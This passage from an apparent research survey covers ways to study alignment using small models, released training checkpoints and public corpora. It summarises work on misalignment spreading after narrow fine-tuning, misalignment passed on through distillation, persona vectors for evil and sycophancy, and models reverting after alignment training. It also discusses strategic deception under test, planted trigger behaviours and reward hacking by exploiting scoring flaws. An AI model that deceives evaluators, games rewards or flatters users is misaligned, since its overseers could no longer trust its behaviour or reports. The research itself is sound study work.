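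Misaligned answers spread mainly within the same task. In a smaller version of the world, training on one task in one domain raised the rate of misaligned answers to that task by 84 to 93 percentage points in all five domains, including one that had almost nothing in common with the training domain. The effect on other tasks ranged from nearly zero to 78 points. Misalignment also spread further from tasks that the aligned model had learned well, although that comparison rests on only six tasks.

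Askin and colleagues found this pattern in ordinary language too, which is evidence that it isn't just a product of the invented rules. They fine-tuned three open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on bad answers about medicine, finance or sport, given as advice, tutoring, critique or summaries. After training on bad medical tutoring, for example, a model's bad answers tended to spread more to tutoring in other subjects than to other kinds of medical request. Each run took 20 to 75 minutes on one GPU.

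### Subliminal learning from a misaligned teacher

Askin and colleagues also studied subliminal learning, in which a teacher model passes traits to a student through seemingly unrelated data. They used three open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. When a student is fine-tuned on the teacher's answers, with the bad ones filtered out, the teacher supplies both the text and the training signal, so it is hard to tell which one carries the trait.

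Askin and colleagues separated the two with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies only the probability it would have given each token. For Llama 3.1 8B, the teachers gave misaligned answers in 52 percent of tests on average. The rate was 30 percent for students fine-tuned on the teachers' filtered answers. It was 41 percent for students trained by on-policy distillation, even though they never trained on text written by a teacher. In a similar test on another model, removing misaligned answers from the students' own writing during training made no difference.

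The prompts still affected how much misalignment the student picked up. In a narrower set of tests, on-policy distillation produced a misalignment rate of 67 percent with general prompts and 25 percent with mathematics problems, compared with 7 percent in the original model. But the teacher largely determined where the misalignment appeared. When a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring scored answers written by a different misaligned model, the student misbehaved in almost the same pattern as when the teacher wrote the answers itself. Checking the training text is therefore not enough to make distillation safe.

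### Varying the pretraining data

Askin and colleagues controlled pretraining in the artificial world, which none of the subliminal-learning experiments needed to do. They trained four models whose pretraining answers were 32.5, 55, 77.5 and 100 percent misaligned, then put all four through the same alignment stage. Finally, they gave one copy of each model narrow misalignment training on the easiest task and another copy on the hardest, which is to list every visited step that belongs to a fixed half of the 64.

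For the easy task, the pretraining share had little effect on the rate of misaligned answers outside the trained combination, which stayed between 15 and 18 percent. For the hard task, that rate rose from about 7 percent in the model with the lowest share to about 15 percent in the model with the highest. Stronger narrow training does not explain the rise, because the ratio of the rate outside the trained combination to the rate within it also rose, from about 0.20 to 0.37. For the easy task, this ratio stayed around 0.3. Askin and colleagues suggest that a model must have seen the misaligned answers to a hard task in pretraining to generalise them widely.

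That may be right, but they trained only one model for each share, although running several seeds would have taken little compute. Raising the share of misaligned answers also lowered the share of aligned ones, and the model at 100 percent was trained on no aligned answers before the alignment stage. The effect could therefore have come from a lack of good examples rather than an excess of bad ones. In a web corpus, though, a developer can add stories about bad AIs without removing any about good ones.

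A simpler explanation is that a model pretrained only on misaligned answers might give more of them both before and after narrow training, because alignment training did not fully remove the tendency. Askin and colleagues appear to report the total rate of misaligned answers after narrow training, not the rise since the alignment stage, so their figures would include any such difference. The flat result for the easy task counts against this explanation, since both experiments started from the same four aligned models. The four models' rates just before narrow training would show whether it is correct.

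### Reinforcement learning on small models

Researchers can keep the same control when training on real text if they choose all of it. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters on public mathematical text and then applied reinforcement learning, a stage that most of the pretraining studies described earlier left out.

The pretraining text included three sets of solved problems. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are written as code in two different styles, while those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary language, so Zhao and colleagues could tell which set an answer resembled. During reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, the reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so it did not directly favour any format.

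The small models nonetheless came to give almost all their answers in a single format, usually within one pass through the problems. This was not always the most common format at the start. One 150-million-parameter model, pretrained on four passes through OpenMathInstruct1, began with 62 percent of its answers in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28 percent in TinyGSM's, but shifted to TinyGSM's. A second model, pretrained on eight passes, started with a similar mixture but shifted to OpenMathInstruct1's format, although its TinyGSM-style answers were more accurate. Its overall accuracy fell.

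This result suggests that a base model's behaviour may be a poor guide to what survives post-training. The two base models looked alike, and the effect of their different data appeared only after reinforcement learning. A disposition that appears in a minority of a base model's answers might likewise spread to nearly all of them or disappear, even if the reward doesn't explicitly measure it. The comparison is imperfect, because the format of a mathematical solution affects how often the model gets it right, and a disposition such as honesty may have no such link to the reward. The outcome also depended on the training settings, since some answers in ordinary language remained when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was stronger.

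Model size also changed the result. After pretraining on all three sets, the 150-million-parameter model converged on TinyGSM's code, while the 1-billion-parameter model converged on ordinary language, even though the larger model had initially used ordinary language least often and had been more accurate with TinyGSM's code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to solve problems in words. From the small model's results, a researcher could have correctly predicted that the larger model would converge on one format, but not which one.

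### When small models predict large ones

Developers often use a proxy model, a small model trained to predict the results of a larger one, when they choose training data. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested the limits of this method. They trained models of several sizes on each of ten training sets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four from automatic selection methods. They then checked whether the sets that gave a small model a low loss on six tests also gave a low loss to a 760-million-parameter model, the largest their budget allowed.

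The losses agreed closely even for proxies with 57 million parameters, which used 175 times less compute than the large model. The gap in compute is much wider than the gap in parameters because the researchers trained larger models on proportionally more text. Proxies with 40 million parameters, which used 370 times less compute, still predicted the large model's losses well on four tests, but less well on the question-answering tests SQuAD and TriviaQA.

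Some proxies were useful even though their accuracy was no better than chance. Accuracy counts only whether the right answer ranks first, so it misses small increases in that answer's probability that show up in the loss. An academic group comparing weak models should therefore record probabilities as well as choices. Agreement on individual questions was less reliable, especially on SQuAD.

These results are encouraging, but they come from an easier problem than those in most alignment experiments. Training sets as different as Wikipedia and a web crawl produce large differences in loss. Tice and colleagues compared training sets that differed in about 1 percent of their tokens, and the outcome they measured was a choice between two actions. The large model in these results was also small by current standards, about a ninth the size of Tice and colleagues' model.

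In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues trained models for 500 steps on artificial sequences of matched brackets before ordinary pretraining. Earlier researchers had found that this warm-up helped models learn from text more efficiently, but only in models of up to a billion parameters and usually on fewer than 2 billion tokens. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested it in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with at least 21 billion tokens for every model.

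The experiments used four kinds of pretraining text: C4 (plain web text) and the mixtures behind the open models Marin, SmolLM3 and Olmo 3. The table shows the average score on ten general benchmarks without the warm-up, and how many points the warm-up added.

| Pretraining text | Score, 500 million parameters | Score, 3 billion parameters | Gain, 500 million parameters | Gain, 3 billion parameters |
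|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin | 47.2 | 54.3 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| SmolLM3 | 46.2 | 52.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| C4 | 43.4 | 48.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Olmo 3 | 42.5 | 42.8 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

Four kinds of text make six pairs, and the small models ranked the text correctly in all six, so a group choosing between these mixtures could have relied on them. In five of the six pairs, they also correctly predicted which text would benefit more from the warm-up. Models with 1 billion parameters did so in only four, although they are closer in size to the large models. Many of the differences are under a point, so some of these results are probably due to chance. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested only the Marin mixture at 7 billion parameters, where the warm-up still added 0.6 points on average.

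The benefit carried over to larger models, but the accepted explanation for it did not hold up. Earlier researchers thought that matching brackets taught models something about grammar. Yamaguchi and colleagues found a consistent improvement in grammar in only one of twelve combinations of model size and text. The warm-up more reliably improved a model's ability to retrieve information from much earlier in a passage, which may be why it helps. The results were already mixed at 500 million parameters, within the range of the earlier studies, so scale alone does not explain why the grammar explanation failed.

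### The risk of testing one checkpoint

The grammar results also show that a single measurement can easily mislead. The test, BLiMP, measures how often a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. For the 500-million-parameter model trained on the SmolLM3 mixture, the warm-up seemed to add 2.93 points at the final checkpoint. Averaged over six checkpoints from the second half of training, including the final one, the difference was −0.28 points. The warm-up was ahead at only two of the six, and the five checkpoints before the final one must have averaged about −0.9.

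When Yamaguchi and colleagues replaced the final checkpoint with the average, the effect on grammar changed sign in 6 of the 12 combinations, while the effect on the general benchmarks changed sign in none. The final checkpoint is therefore not always misleading, but researchers need to compare a difference of two or three points with how much scores on the same test vary from one checkpoint to the next.

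Averaging checkpoints takes little extra compute, since the training run produces them anyway, but it cannot replace repeated runs. The checkpoints come from one starting point and one order of the data, so they may all reflect the same chance effects. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained three seeds for the 3-billion-parameter model on the Marin mixture. The general gain was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, while the effect on grammar ranged from −0.3 to 0.9. Alignment researchers who want to average a result after post-training must also post-train every checkpoint separately, which these tests avoided but which is practical for a small model.

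### Mechanisms and capable behaviour

Whether researchers can use small models to study an alignment question depends largely on whether those models are capable of the behavior being studied. Small models can give several answers in different formats, so researchers can use them to study how reinforcement learning selects among those answers. They can also learn a rule in one setting and apply it in another, which lets researchers study how a narrow change spreads to other settings. Both are questions about mechanism, and a small model's simplicity helps because it leaves fewer possible causes.

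Small models are less suited to studying strategic deception, in which a model works out that it is in training or under test and behaves well for that reason, while keeping an aim it would pursue elsewhere. To do this, the model has to understand its situation, predict how people will react and stick to a plan. The model in Askin and colleagues' world has nobody to deceive and no concept of harm, so its failure to deceive would be no evidence about whether a capable assistant would deceive. Even much simpler effects can require a model of a certain size. For example, the ship-dispatch documents had no effect on the smallest Gemma.

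Researchers can build a stand-in for a deceptive model by training a small model to answer well when a marker is present and badly when it is absent, then testing whether further training removes the bad answers. This measures how durable a planted response is, but it does not show whether ordinary training would ever lead a model to deceive. Measuring probabilities instead of choices does not solve this problem, because a small model that cannot plan anything may still give a deceptive sentence a high probability if such sentences are common in its training text.

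Defenders of small models can reply that a mechanism found in a small model still yields a prediction that others can test on a large one, and that testing the prediction costs less than discovering the mechanism. The result on hard tasks in the artificial world is an example. If it holds for language, models with different pretraining data should differ in how widely misalignment spreads after fine-tuning on tasks they do poorly, but not on tasks they do well. Tice and colleagues released their models, so a group could fine-tune each one on bad answers to an easy task and a hard one without pretraining anything. Tice and colleagues already found no consistent difference between their models after training on bad advice. That fits the prediction if giving advice counts as an easy task, but this classification would be made after the result was known. The test would be convincing only if the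 group decided which tasks were hard before seeing the results.

The reply is good if the mechanism is first well established in the small models. The grammar explanation for the bracket warm-up also came from small models and made a clear prediction, but it failed even at a size close to the original. A prediction can also be broadly right but wrong about what matters most for safety. Suppose a capable model can earn the same reward honestly or by deceiving its users. Zhao and colleagues' experiments suggest that reinforcement learning would make one of these approaches dominant, but their two model sizes settled on different formats, so researchers could not rely on a small model to show which. They would have to test the capable model itself or, if its developer keeps it closed, a smaller analogue that the developer provides.

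## Observing released checkpoints

Some developers publish checkpoints saved during a model's training along with the finished model, so outsiders can run the same test on many of them and see when a behaviour appeared. This lets a university group study the training of a model much larger than any it could train itself, often with very little computing power. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) examines 37 early checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model and 20 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter one. Its main experiments took about six hours on an Apple graphics processor.

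Researchers can also branch off by starting new training from a saved checkpoint. Training two copies of the same checkpoint differently can show what causes a change, as well as when it happens.

### The main checkpoint suites

The research group EleutherAI released Pythia, the best-known suite, in 2023. Its ten models were all trained on the same text, and each has 154 checkpoints. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine training runs at each of the five smallest sizes, with new random starting weights and a new order of the data. The other suites in the table come from the open-source project LLM360 (Amber and Crystal), Ai2 (Olmo and Olmicro), a group of Swiss public institutions (Apertus) and the company Hugging Face (SmolLM3).

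| Suite | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Checkpoint spacing | Runs per size | Data public | Public post-training stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million to 12 billion | 300 billion | Steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on to 512, then every 1,000 steps (2.1 billion tokens) | 1 | Yes | None |
| PolyPythias | 14 million to 410 million | 300 billion | Same as Pythia | 9 extra | Yes | None |
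| Amber | 7 billion | About 1.3 trillion | About 3.5 billion tokens | 1 | Yes | Chat versions |
| Crystal | 7 billion | About 1.4 trillion | About 10 billion tokens | 1 | Yes | Chat version |
| Olmo 2 | 1 to 32 billion | Up to 6 trillion | As close as 1,000 steps | 1 | Yes | Fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning |
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | Up to 5.9 trillion | About 4.2 billion tokens (7B model) | 1 | Yes | Fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning |
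| Apertus | 8 and 70 billion | 15 trillion | About 210 billion tokens (8B model) | 1 | Yes | Finished assistant |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 11.2 trillion | About 94 billion tokens | 1 | Yes | Several |
| Olmicro | 275 million to 2.7 billion | 423 billion to 5.07 trillion | Mostly every 1,000 steps | 1 | Yes | None |

Pythia is still the best suite for comparing model sizes, because differences between its models cannot come from their training text. But its models are too weak to show many of the behaviours that alignment researchers care about. Even the 12-billion-parameter model scores at chance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and *Olmicro* (2026) reports that it scores below 5 percent on school mathematics problems.

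Ai2 designed Olmicro as a modern replacement, with 1,707 checkpoints across five sizes. Its largest model roughly matches SmolLM3 on Ai2's benchmarks after less than half as much training. A trend line through the four smaller models predicted the largest one's average score to within 0.3 points. That is encouraging for studies of ability, though a benchmark average may be much easier to predict than a tendency to deceive. Larger Olmicro models were trained on more text, so a difference between two sizes could come from the size or the extra text.

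Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 are more useful for studying persistence because Ai2 also published the stages of post-training. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), for example, loads Olmo 2 1B as a base model, after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and at two later points in its post-training. Ettinger and colleagues also released versions of Olmo 3 7B that went straight from base model to reinforcement learning, so outsiders can check whether a behaviour depends on the stages in between. Olmicro doesn't yet allow this, because Ai2 reports results for post-trained versions but hasn't released those models or the code for making them.

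The Olmo 3 release is also complete enough for others to repeat the whole run. Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (*Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, 2026) retrained the 7-billion-parameter model on Google's chips and matched the original on held-out tests through both pretraining and midtraining. Few university groups could afford to do this, but they can rely on the published recipe being the one actually used.

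### When character traits appear

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) made the most direct use of these suites for alignment so far in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They studied when a model first internally represents four traits: evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), impoliteness and humour. A persona vector is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait, and adding it to the activations makes the model express the trait more.

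Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so the group could not simply tell them to be evil. Instead, they wrote pairs of descriptions of a man called Alex. In one description of each pair, Alex wants to make people suffer, and in the other, he wants to help them. After each description, the model continued a sentence about a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's wallet full of cash. For each trait, five pairs of descriptions and 20 situations gave 100 prompts with the trait and 100 with its opposite.

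GPT-4.1-mini scored every continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the group kept only those that scored above 50 on both. They recorded the activations at one layer, averaged them over the tokens that the model had written, and subtracted:

v = h̄₊ − h̄₋

Here h̄₊ is the average for continuations that show the trait and h̄₋ the average for continuations that show its opposite. To test the vector, they added it to the activations h while the model was writing:

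h ← h + c · μ · v ÷ ‖v‖

Dividing by ‖v‖, the vector's length, leaves only its direction. The factor μ is the typical size of the model's activations at that layer, which changes a lot during training. The factor c sets the strength of the push. At c = 0.5, the usual setting for Olmo 3, the push is half the size of a typical activation. The effect is measured as the rise in the trait score on 20 new situations, with ten continuations of each. Every experiment ran on a single A100.

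The group also tried random directions and vectors built from the same continuations with shuffled labels. Both had little effect, while the real vectors had three to ten times as much. Disturbing a model's activations therefore does not by itself explain the effect.

#### The date of onset

The group tested 17 Olmo 3 7B checkpoints, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens, most of them from early in training. The first usable vectors came at about 13 billion tokens, or 0.22 percent of the way through training. At 21 billion tokens, the model without steering continued a sentence about Alex's business competitors by writing that he would make things nobody else could. With the evil vector added, it wrote that the only way to get rid of them was to kill them. Sycophancy and impoliteness were also easy to induce by then. Humour was much weaker and could barely be induced even at the end of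 pretraining.

This gives the latest point at which the traits could have appeared. The method needs coherent text that shows the trait, so it fails on checkpoints that can't yet write such text, even if they already represent the trait internally. The 13 billion tokens may therefore mark when Olmo 3 learned to write well enough for the test.

The replication on Apertus 8B used 15 checkpoints, from 210 billion to 15 trillion training tokens, and found usable vectors at the first one. This supports the claim that traits exist fairly early in a second model trained on different data. It cannot confirm that they appear as early as they did in Olmo 3, because Apertus had been trained on about 16 times as much text by its first checkpoint as Olmo 3 had when its vectors appeared.

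#### From base model to assistant

The group then added vectors from the base checkpoints to the finished Olmo 3 assistant. Even early vectors induced their traits, and vectors from later checkpoints generally worked better. Among the post-training stages, supervised fine-tuning weakened the effect only for impoliteness, DPO weakened it for evil and sycophancy, and reinforcement learning made little further difference.

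The early vectors worked, but they were far from identical to the final ones. The cosine similarity between the earliest vectors and those from the end of pretraining was about 0.3, an angle of roughly 73 degrees. Two random directions in a space with as many dimensions as Olmo 3 7B's activations (4,096) would typically have a similarity of about 0.016, so the resemblance isn't due to chance, but most of the early vector is orthogonal to the final one. In both Olmo 3 and Apertus, sadism also became more common in the evil continuations as training went on.

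The group also extracted a direction for evil from dialogues and from short stories. Any two of the three vectors had a similarity below 0.5, so there is no single direction for evil. Each vector still raised evil scores in the tests built for the other two, by about 6 to 17 points on average from a starting level of about 2. Many continuations hardly changed, however, and some became extremely malicious.

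Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining forms these traits and post-training mostly strengthens or weakens their expression, so auditing a base model can reveal something about the assistant made from it. The Olmo 3 results support this reasonably well, but Apertus is an important exception. Evil vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished Apertus assistant, so an auditor relying on one of those checkpoints would have tracked a direction that no longer mattered much.

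The experiments show that pushing an assistant's activations in a certain direction makes it malicious, but not that its ordinary behaviour depends on that direction.

The group's practical advice, to intervene on traits in the earliest part of pretraining, has the weakest support. A trait that appears early isn't necessarily easier to change early. Tice and colleagues found that documents about well-behaved AIs worked about as well at the end of training as throughout it. A clear representation of evil may even be useful, since Li and colleagues' models became easier to correct after training on some toxic text. To test the advice, researchers would have to intervene at different times and compare the finished assistants.

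### What a date can and cannot show

Dating a trait is difficult partly because the date depends on how researchers measure the trait. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is about the readout, the last set of weights, which converts a model's internal state into a score for every possible next token. The model has to learn these weights too, so it may hold a piece of information internally before its outputs can express it.

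By step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's training, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the model's internal state whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, but the model still did no better than chance at choosing between "is" and "are". Someone who tested only its answers would have concluded that it learned the distinction later than it did.

He and colleagues also tested the cause. They trained small models from the same starting weights and changed only how fast the readout learned. With a faster readout, the outputs caught up with the internal state sooner, but the final losses were nearly the same. Two training runs could therefore give different dates for the same trait even if the final models predict text equally well. Each setting was run only once, on models with 31 million parameters. The readout makes up an unusually large share of the weights in models this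 small, so the effect may be smaller in large models.

The delay matters mainly near the start of training, when the persona vectors appeared. In Pythia, the readout reorganised most between 0.4 and 1.1 percent of the way through training. In Olmo 2 7B, the largest changes came between 1 and 3 percent, although that result was not statistically clear. The first persona vectors in Olmo 3 appeared at 0.22 percent. If Olmo 3 developed similarly, its readout was still immature then, which is another reason to suspect that the traits were present before the model could write about them.

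The order in which skills appear may be more dependable than the point in training at which they appear. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from the Pythia, Olmo 2, Olmo 3 and LLM360 families on 91 simple tasks, ranging from copying a word to arithmetic with several steps. They counted a skill as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. Models learned copying first, and they usually learned tasks that combined two skills no earlier than the skills themselves.

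If dangerous abilities followed an order like this, developers could treat simpler skills as an early warning, but none of the 91 tasks involves a dangerous ability. The result also depends on the definition of "appear". When Liu and colleagues dated each skill to when a model reached a fraction of its own best score, instead of a fixed threshold, the agreement between models dropped substantially.

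Correctly dating a change in a model's behavior does not establish its cause. Suppose, hypothetically, that an Olmo 3 model starts to flatter users between steps 5,000 and 6,000. It trained on about 4.2 billion tokens in that interval, and one group of documents among them may be responsible. But the flattery may instead have depended on a skill the model had only just acquired, or the change may have built up since the beginning of training and only then become measurable. Retraining from step 5,000 without the suspected documents, as in *Rewriting History*, would show whether they were responsible.

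### Separating pretraining from fine-tuning

Researchers can also use released models to study which stage of training a behaviour comes from. The simplest way is to compare a model before and after each stage. *Coopshift* (2026) does this for cooperation, using 21 released checkpoints, with a base model, a fine-tuned model and a more fully aligned model from each of seven model families. Comparing checkpoints within a family shows what a stage changed, but differences between families are much harder to explain because the families differ in several ways at once.

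*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak et al., 2025) dealt with this problem by swapping the fine-tuning data between two base models. Fine-tuning base models A and B on each of datasets 1 and 2 produces four assistants, A1, A2, B1 and B2. A1 should resemble A2 if a behaviour comes mainly from the base model, and B1 if it comes mainly from the fine-tuning data.

They applied this design to more than 30 cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists have found in people. They also repeated the fine-tuning with several seeds to see how much the biases varied by chance. Chance had some effect, but assistants that shared a base model resembled each other more than those that shared only their fine-tuning data.

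The swap needs only fine-tuning, but it can't separate the effect of the pretraining text from other differences between the base models, such as their architecture. The result also depends on the amount of fine-tuning, since a small dataset is unlikely to outweigh trillions of tokens of pretraining. The models that Tice and colleagues released would suit this design well, because they differ mainly in the text about AI they were trained on. A group could apply each of two sets of safety training to both the filtered and unfiltered models and see whether the filtering or the safety training made more difference.

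In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji and colleagues (2025) found that aligned models tend to revert to their pretrained behaviour when training continues, which they call elasticity. In one experiment, they fine-tuned models on examples of desirable behaviour and then on examples of the opposite. Desirable behaviour fell quickly at first, then more slowly once the models were close to their pretrained behaviour.

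Their explanation treats training as a form of data compression. When further training disturbs a model that has learned from a very large dataset and a small one, it should lose more of what it learned from the small one, roughly in proportion to the ratio of their sizes. With 6 trillion tokens of pretraining and 6 billion of alignment training, that ratio would be 1,000. If this is right, it is a strong argument for teaching good behaviour during pretraining, where later training would disturb it less. But the theory is highly idealised, and the experiment's results may have a simpler explanation. Training on examples of bad behaviour would make almost any model behave worse, even if nothing pulled it back towards its pretrained state.

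Ji and colleagues also reported that elasticity grows with model size and with the amount of pretraining. To study the effect of pretraining, they took checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, saved at 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens, and fine-tuned each in the same way. This shows how a group can use branching to study pretraining without paying for it. However, the checkpoints differ in more than the amount of training text, because only the last one had finished training.

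### Reinforcement learning from early checkpoints

Ai2 recommends branching as one of the main uses of Olmicro, but branching often requires more than the model's weights. Common training methods keep running averages of earlier adjustments to every weight, and a pretraining run that resumes without them will not continue exactly as the original did. *Olmicro* notes that Ai2 released these averages along with the weights. They matter less for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which normally start with fresh averages.

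*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) tests what happens when reinforcement learning, which usually comes last in training, starts much earlier. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. They then trained three copies of each checkpoint on mathematics. One copy received only reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers, another received only supervised fine-tuning on written solutions, and the third received fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

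Reinforcement learning worked surprisingly early in pretraining. After 4 billion tokens, it raised the share of school mathematics problems the model solved on its first attempt from about 2 to about 18 percent. From about 10 billion tokens on, reinforcement learning alone did better than fine-tuning alone and about as well as the two together. On competition problems, it improved every checkpoint by 5 to 10 points but never did as well as training that included written solutions.

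Early on, between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some seeds produced large gains and others none, so the researchers ran four seeds and reported the best one. The 18 percent is therefore what reinforcement learning can achieve from that checkpoint, and an average run would do worse. In a comparison of two seeds, training rewards were almost identical, but only one of the models got better at solving new problems. In alignment training, a model could likewise earn high rewards for honest answers and still be no more honest elsewhere.

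The researchers pretrained their own model so they would know how much mathematics it had trained on. This is hard to measure in public suites, which use trillions of tokens of mostly web text. Their data was 20 percent high-quality mathematics, so the model had trained on roughly 800 million tokens of it by the 4-billion-token checkpoint. A model trained on ordinary web text would probably need more tokens before reinforcement learning worked.

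An alignment group could use the same design to study cheating. It could apply the same reinforcement learning to several Olmo 3 checkpoints, using tasks that a model can pass either honestly or by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. If later checkpoints cheated more often after this training, something in the intervening pretraining would have made cheating more likely. The cause might only be greater skill at finding flaws, so the group would also have to measure how often each checkpoint found the flaw before reinforcement learning began. This experiment would cost far less than pretraining new models, but it could not test the effect of text that was not in Olmo 3's pretraining data.

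### Unfinished models and single runs

An intermediate checkpoint is an unfinished model, which complicates all comparisons between checkpoints. Training normally starts with large adjustments to the weights and ends with very small ones, and these last adjustments noticeably improve the model. A checkpoint from the middle of a run has not had them.

Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *EvoLM*. They trained billion-parameter models in complete runs of 20 and 40 billion tokens, and compared them with checkpoints taken at the same token counts from a run planned for 160 billion. They then gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning. The mathematics columns show the percentage of problems each model answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts.

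| Model | General benchmarks before fine-tuning | Easiest mathematics problems | Next easiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, finished run | 46.4 | 17.9 | 15.1 |
| 20 billion tokens, intermediate checkpoint | 46.1 | 11.4 | 12.6 |
| 40 billion tokens, finished run | 49.4 | 18.0 | 14.9 |
| 40 billion tokens, intermediate checkpoint | 49.1 | 9.4 | 8.7 |

Before fine-tuning, the finished models were ahead by only about 0.3 points. Afterwards, the finished 40-billion-token model solved nearly twice as many of the easiest problems as the checkpoint did. This is one experiment with weak models, but it raises a concern about measuring persistence along a series of checkpoints. A trait might seem to survive post-training better at the end of pretraining only because the last checkpoint was finished properly. The same doubt applies to the TinyLlama result on elasticity.

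Researchers can get around this in two ways. They can briefly continue training from each checkpoint while lowering the learning rate to zero. Or they can use the more than 100 models that Qi and colleagues released, which have 1 or 4 billion parameters and each come from a complete training run. Both methods allow a fair comparison of different amounts of pretraining, though neither gives as detailed a timeline as a run with hundreds of checkpoints.

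Most suites also contain only one run per size, so a pattern might be an accident of a single run. PolyPythias provides the best evidence of how often this happens. Van der Wal and colleagues found two clear outliers among its 50 runs, which include the originals. Both outliers had 410 million parameters and sudden jumps in training loss. The other runs developed similarly, which is reassuring for studies of average performance.

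It is less reassuring for studies of particular answers. The researchers measured how often two training runs gave the same answer, using a score on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. By the end of training, the score was about 0.5. On a test with four equally popular options, that would mean giving the same answer to about 62 percent of questions, so two models can have the same accuracy and still disagree on more than a third of the questions. A researcher who finds that one Olmo 3 checkpoint endorses a particular harmful action cannot assume that a model from a second training run would also endorse it.

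Agreement between different suites can partly make up for missing seeds. A pattern that appears in both Olmo 3 and Apertus is unlikely to be an accident of one run. Disagreement is harder to interpret. The failure of early evil vectors in the Apertus assistant might be due to its data, its post-training or chance, and a single run is not enough to tell which.

Gaps at the start of training cause a different problem, which is that they can hide the order in which behaviors emerge. The Olmo 3 checkpoints listed in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) go from step 0 straight to step 1,000, by which point the model has read about 4.2 billion tokens. Pythia has ten checkpoints between its untrained model and step 1,000. Between roughly steps 100 and 1,000, the PolyPythias models began to learn grammatical gender and at the same time developed a strong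 preference for male words. In a suite without early checkpoints, both would already be present in the first trained checkpoint, and researchers couldn't tell which came first. Ai2 released a separate set of early checkpoints for Olmo 2 1B, but these are also 1,000 steps apart.

Finally, the effects of a faulty file can be mistaken for a discovery. If an upload contains the wrong weights, a plot of the model's behaviour may show a jump that never happened in training, and if two checkpoints contain the same weights, it may show a false pause. Researchers can catch many such errors by measuring every checkpoint's loss on the same passage before they test anything else. Recording exactly which files they used also helps. *Answering in the User's Variety* gives a digital fingerprint for each of its checkpoints, so that anyone who repeats the work can tell whether a file has changed.

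## Tracing behaviour to released training data

Researchers can use checkpoints to find when a behaviour appeared, but they need the training text to look for its cause. With a published corpus, they can count how often a theme appears, search for text that matches the model's output, and estimate which documents shaped a behaviour.

Counting needs the fewest resources of these methods, because a random sample is often enough. Suppose a language model labels 10,000 documents from a corpus and finds that 1 percent are about AI. The standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 10,000), or about 0.1 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 0.8 and 1.2 percent, even if the corpus has a billion documents. The definition of "about AI" affects the estimate much more than sampling error does. For example, the broad word list that Tice and colleagues used flagged 9.3 percent of their pretraining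 data. Sampling fails for rare themes. If a theme appears in one document per million, a sample of 10,000 will probably contain no examples, so researchers have to search the whole corpus for keywords.

### The main public corpora

| Corpus | Publisher | Size | Licence | Models trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Ai2 | 6 trillion tokens | ODC-By (free use with attribution) | Olmo 3 |
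| DCLM-Baseline | DataComp, a research collaboration | About 4 trillion tokens | CC BY (free use with attribution) | DCLM 7B, with added code and mathematics |
| FineWeb | Hugging Face | More than 15 trillion tokens | ODC-By | Small test models; a subset went into SmolLM3 |
| Common Pile | EleutherAI and partners | 8 terabytes | Public domain or open licence, depending on the source | Comma 7B |
| Nemotron pretraining data | Nvidia | More than 6 trillion tokens | Mostly Nvidia's own terms | Nemotron models |

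A corpus is most useful for tracing if a model was trained on exactly that text. Ettinger and colleagues released a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text and the 6-trillion-token mix they drew from it for Olmo 3. The mix repeats some documents, so counting a theme's occurrences in the pool would give the wrong frequency for Olmo 3's training data. The team also released a sample mix of 150 billion tokens for groups with less computing power.

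FineWeb is mainly a dataset that developers combine with other data, so finding a document in it does not show that a particular model was trained on that document. Nvidia has published much, but not all, of the training data for its Nemotron models, so a Nemotron model may have been trained on a certain kind of text even if a search of the published data finds none.

### Searching for matching text

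Infini-gram, a search engine for very large corpora, finds exact matches quickly because it builds a sorted index in advance. It lists every position in the corpus and sorts the list by the text that starts there, so all the places where "the robot refused" occurs are next to each other. To find them, it checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats. This takes about 42 checks in a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens, and the length of the block of matches is the number of occurrences.

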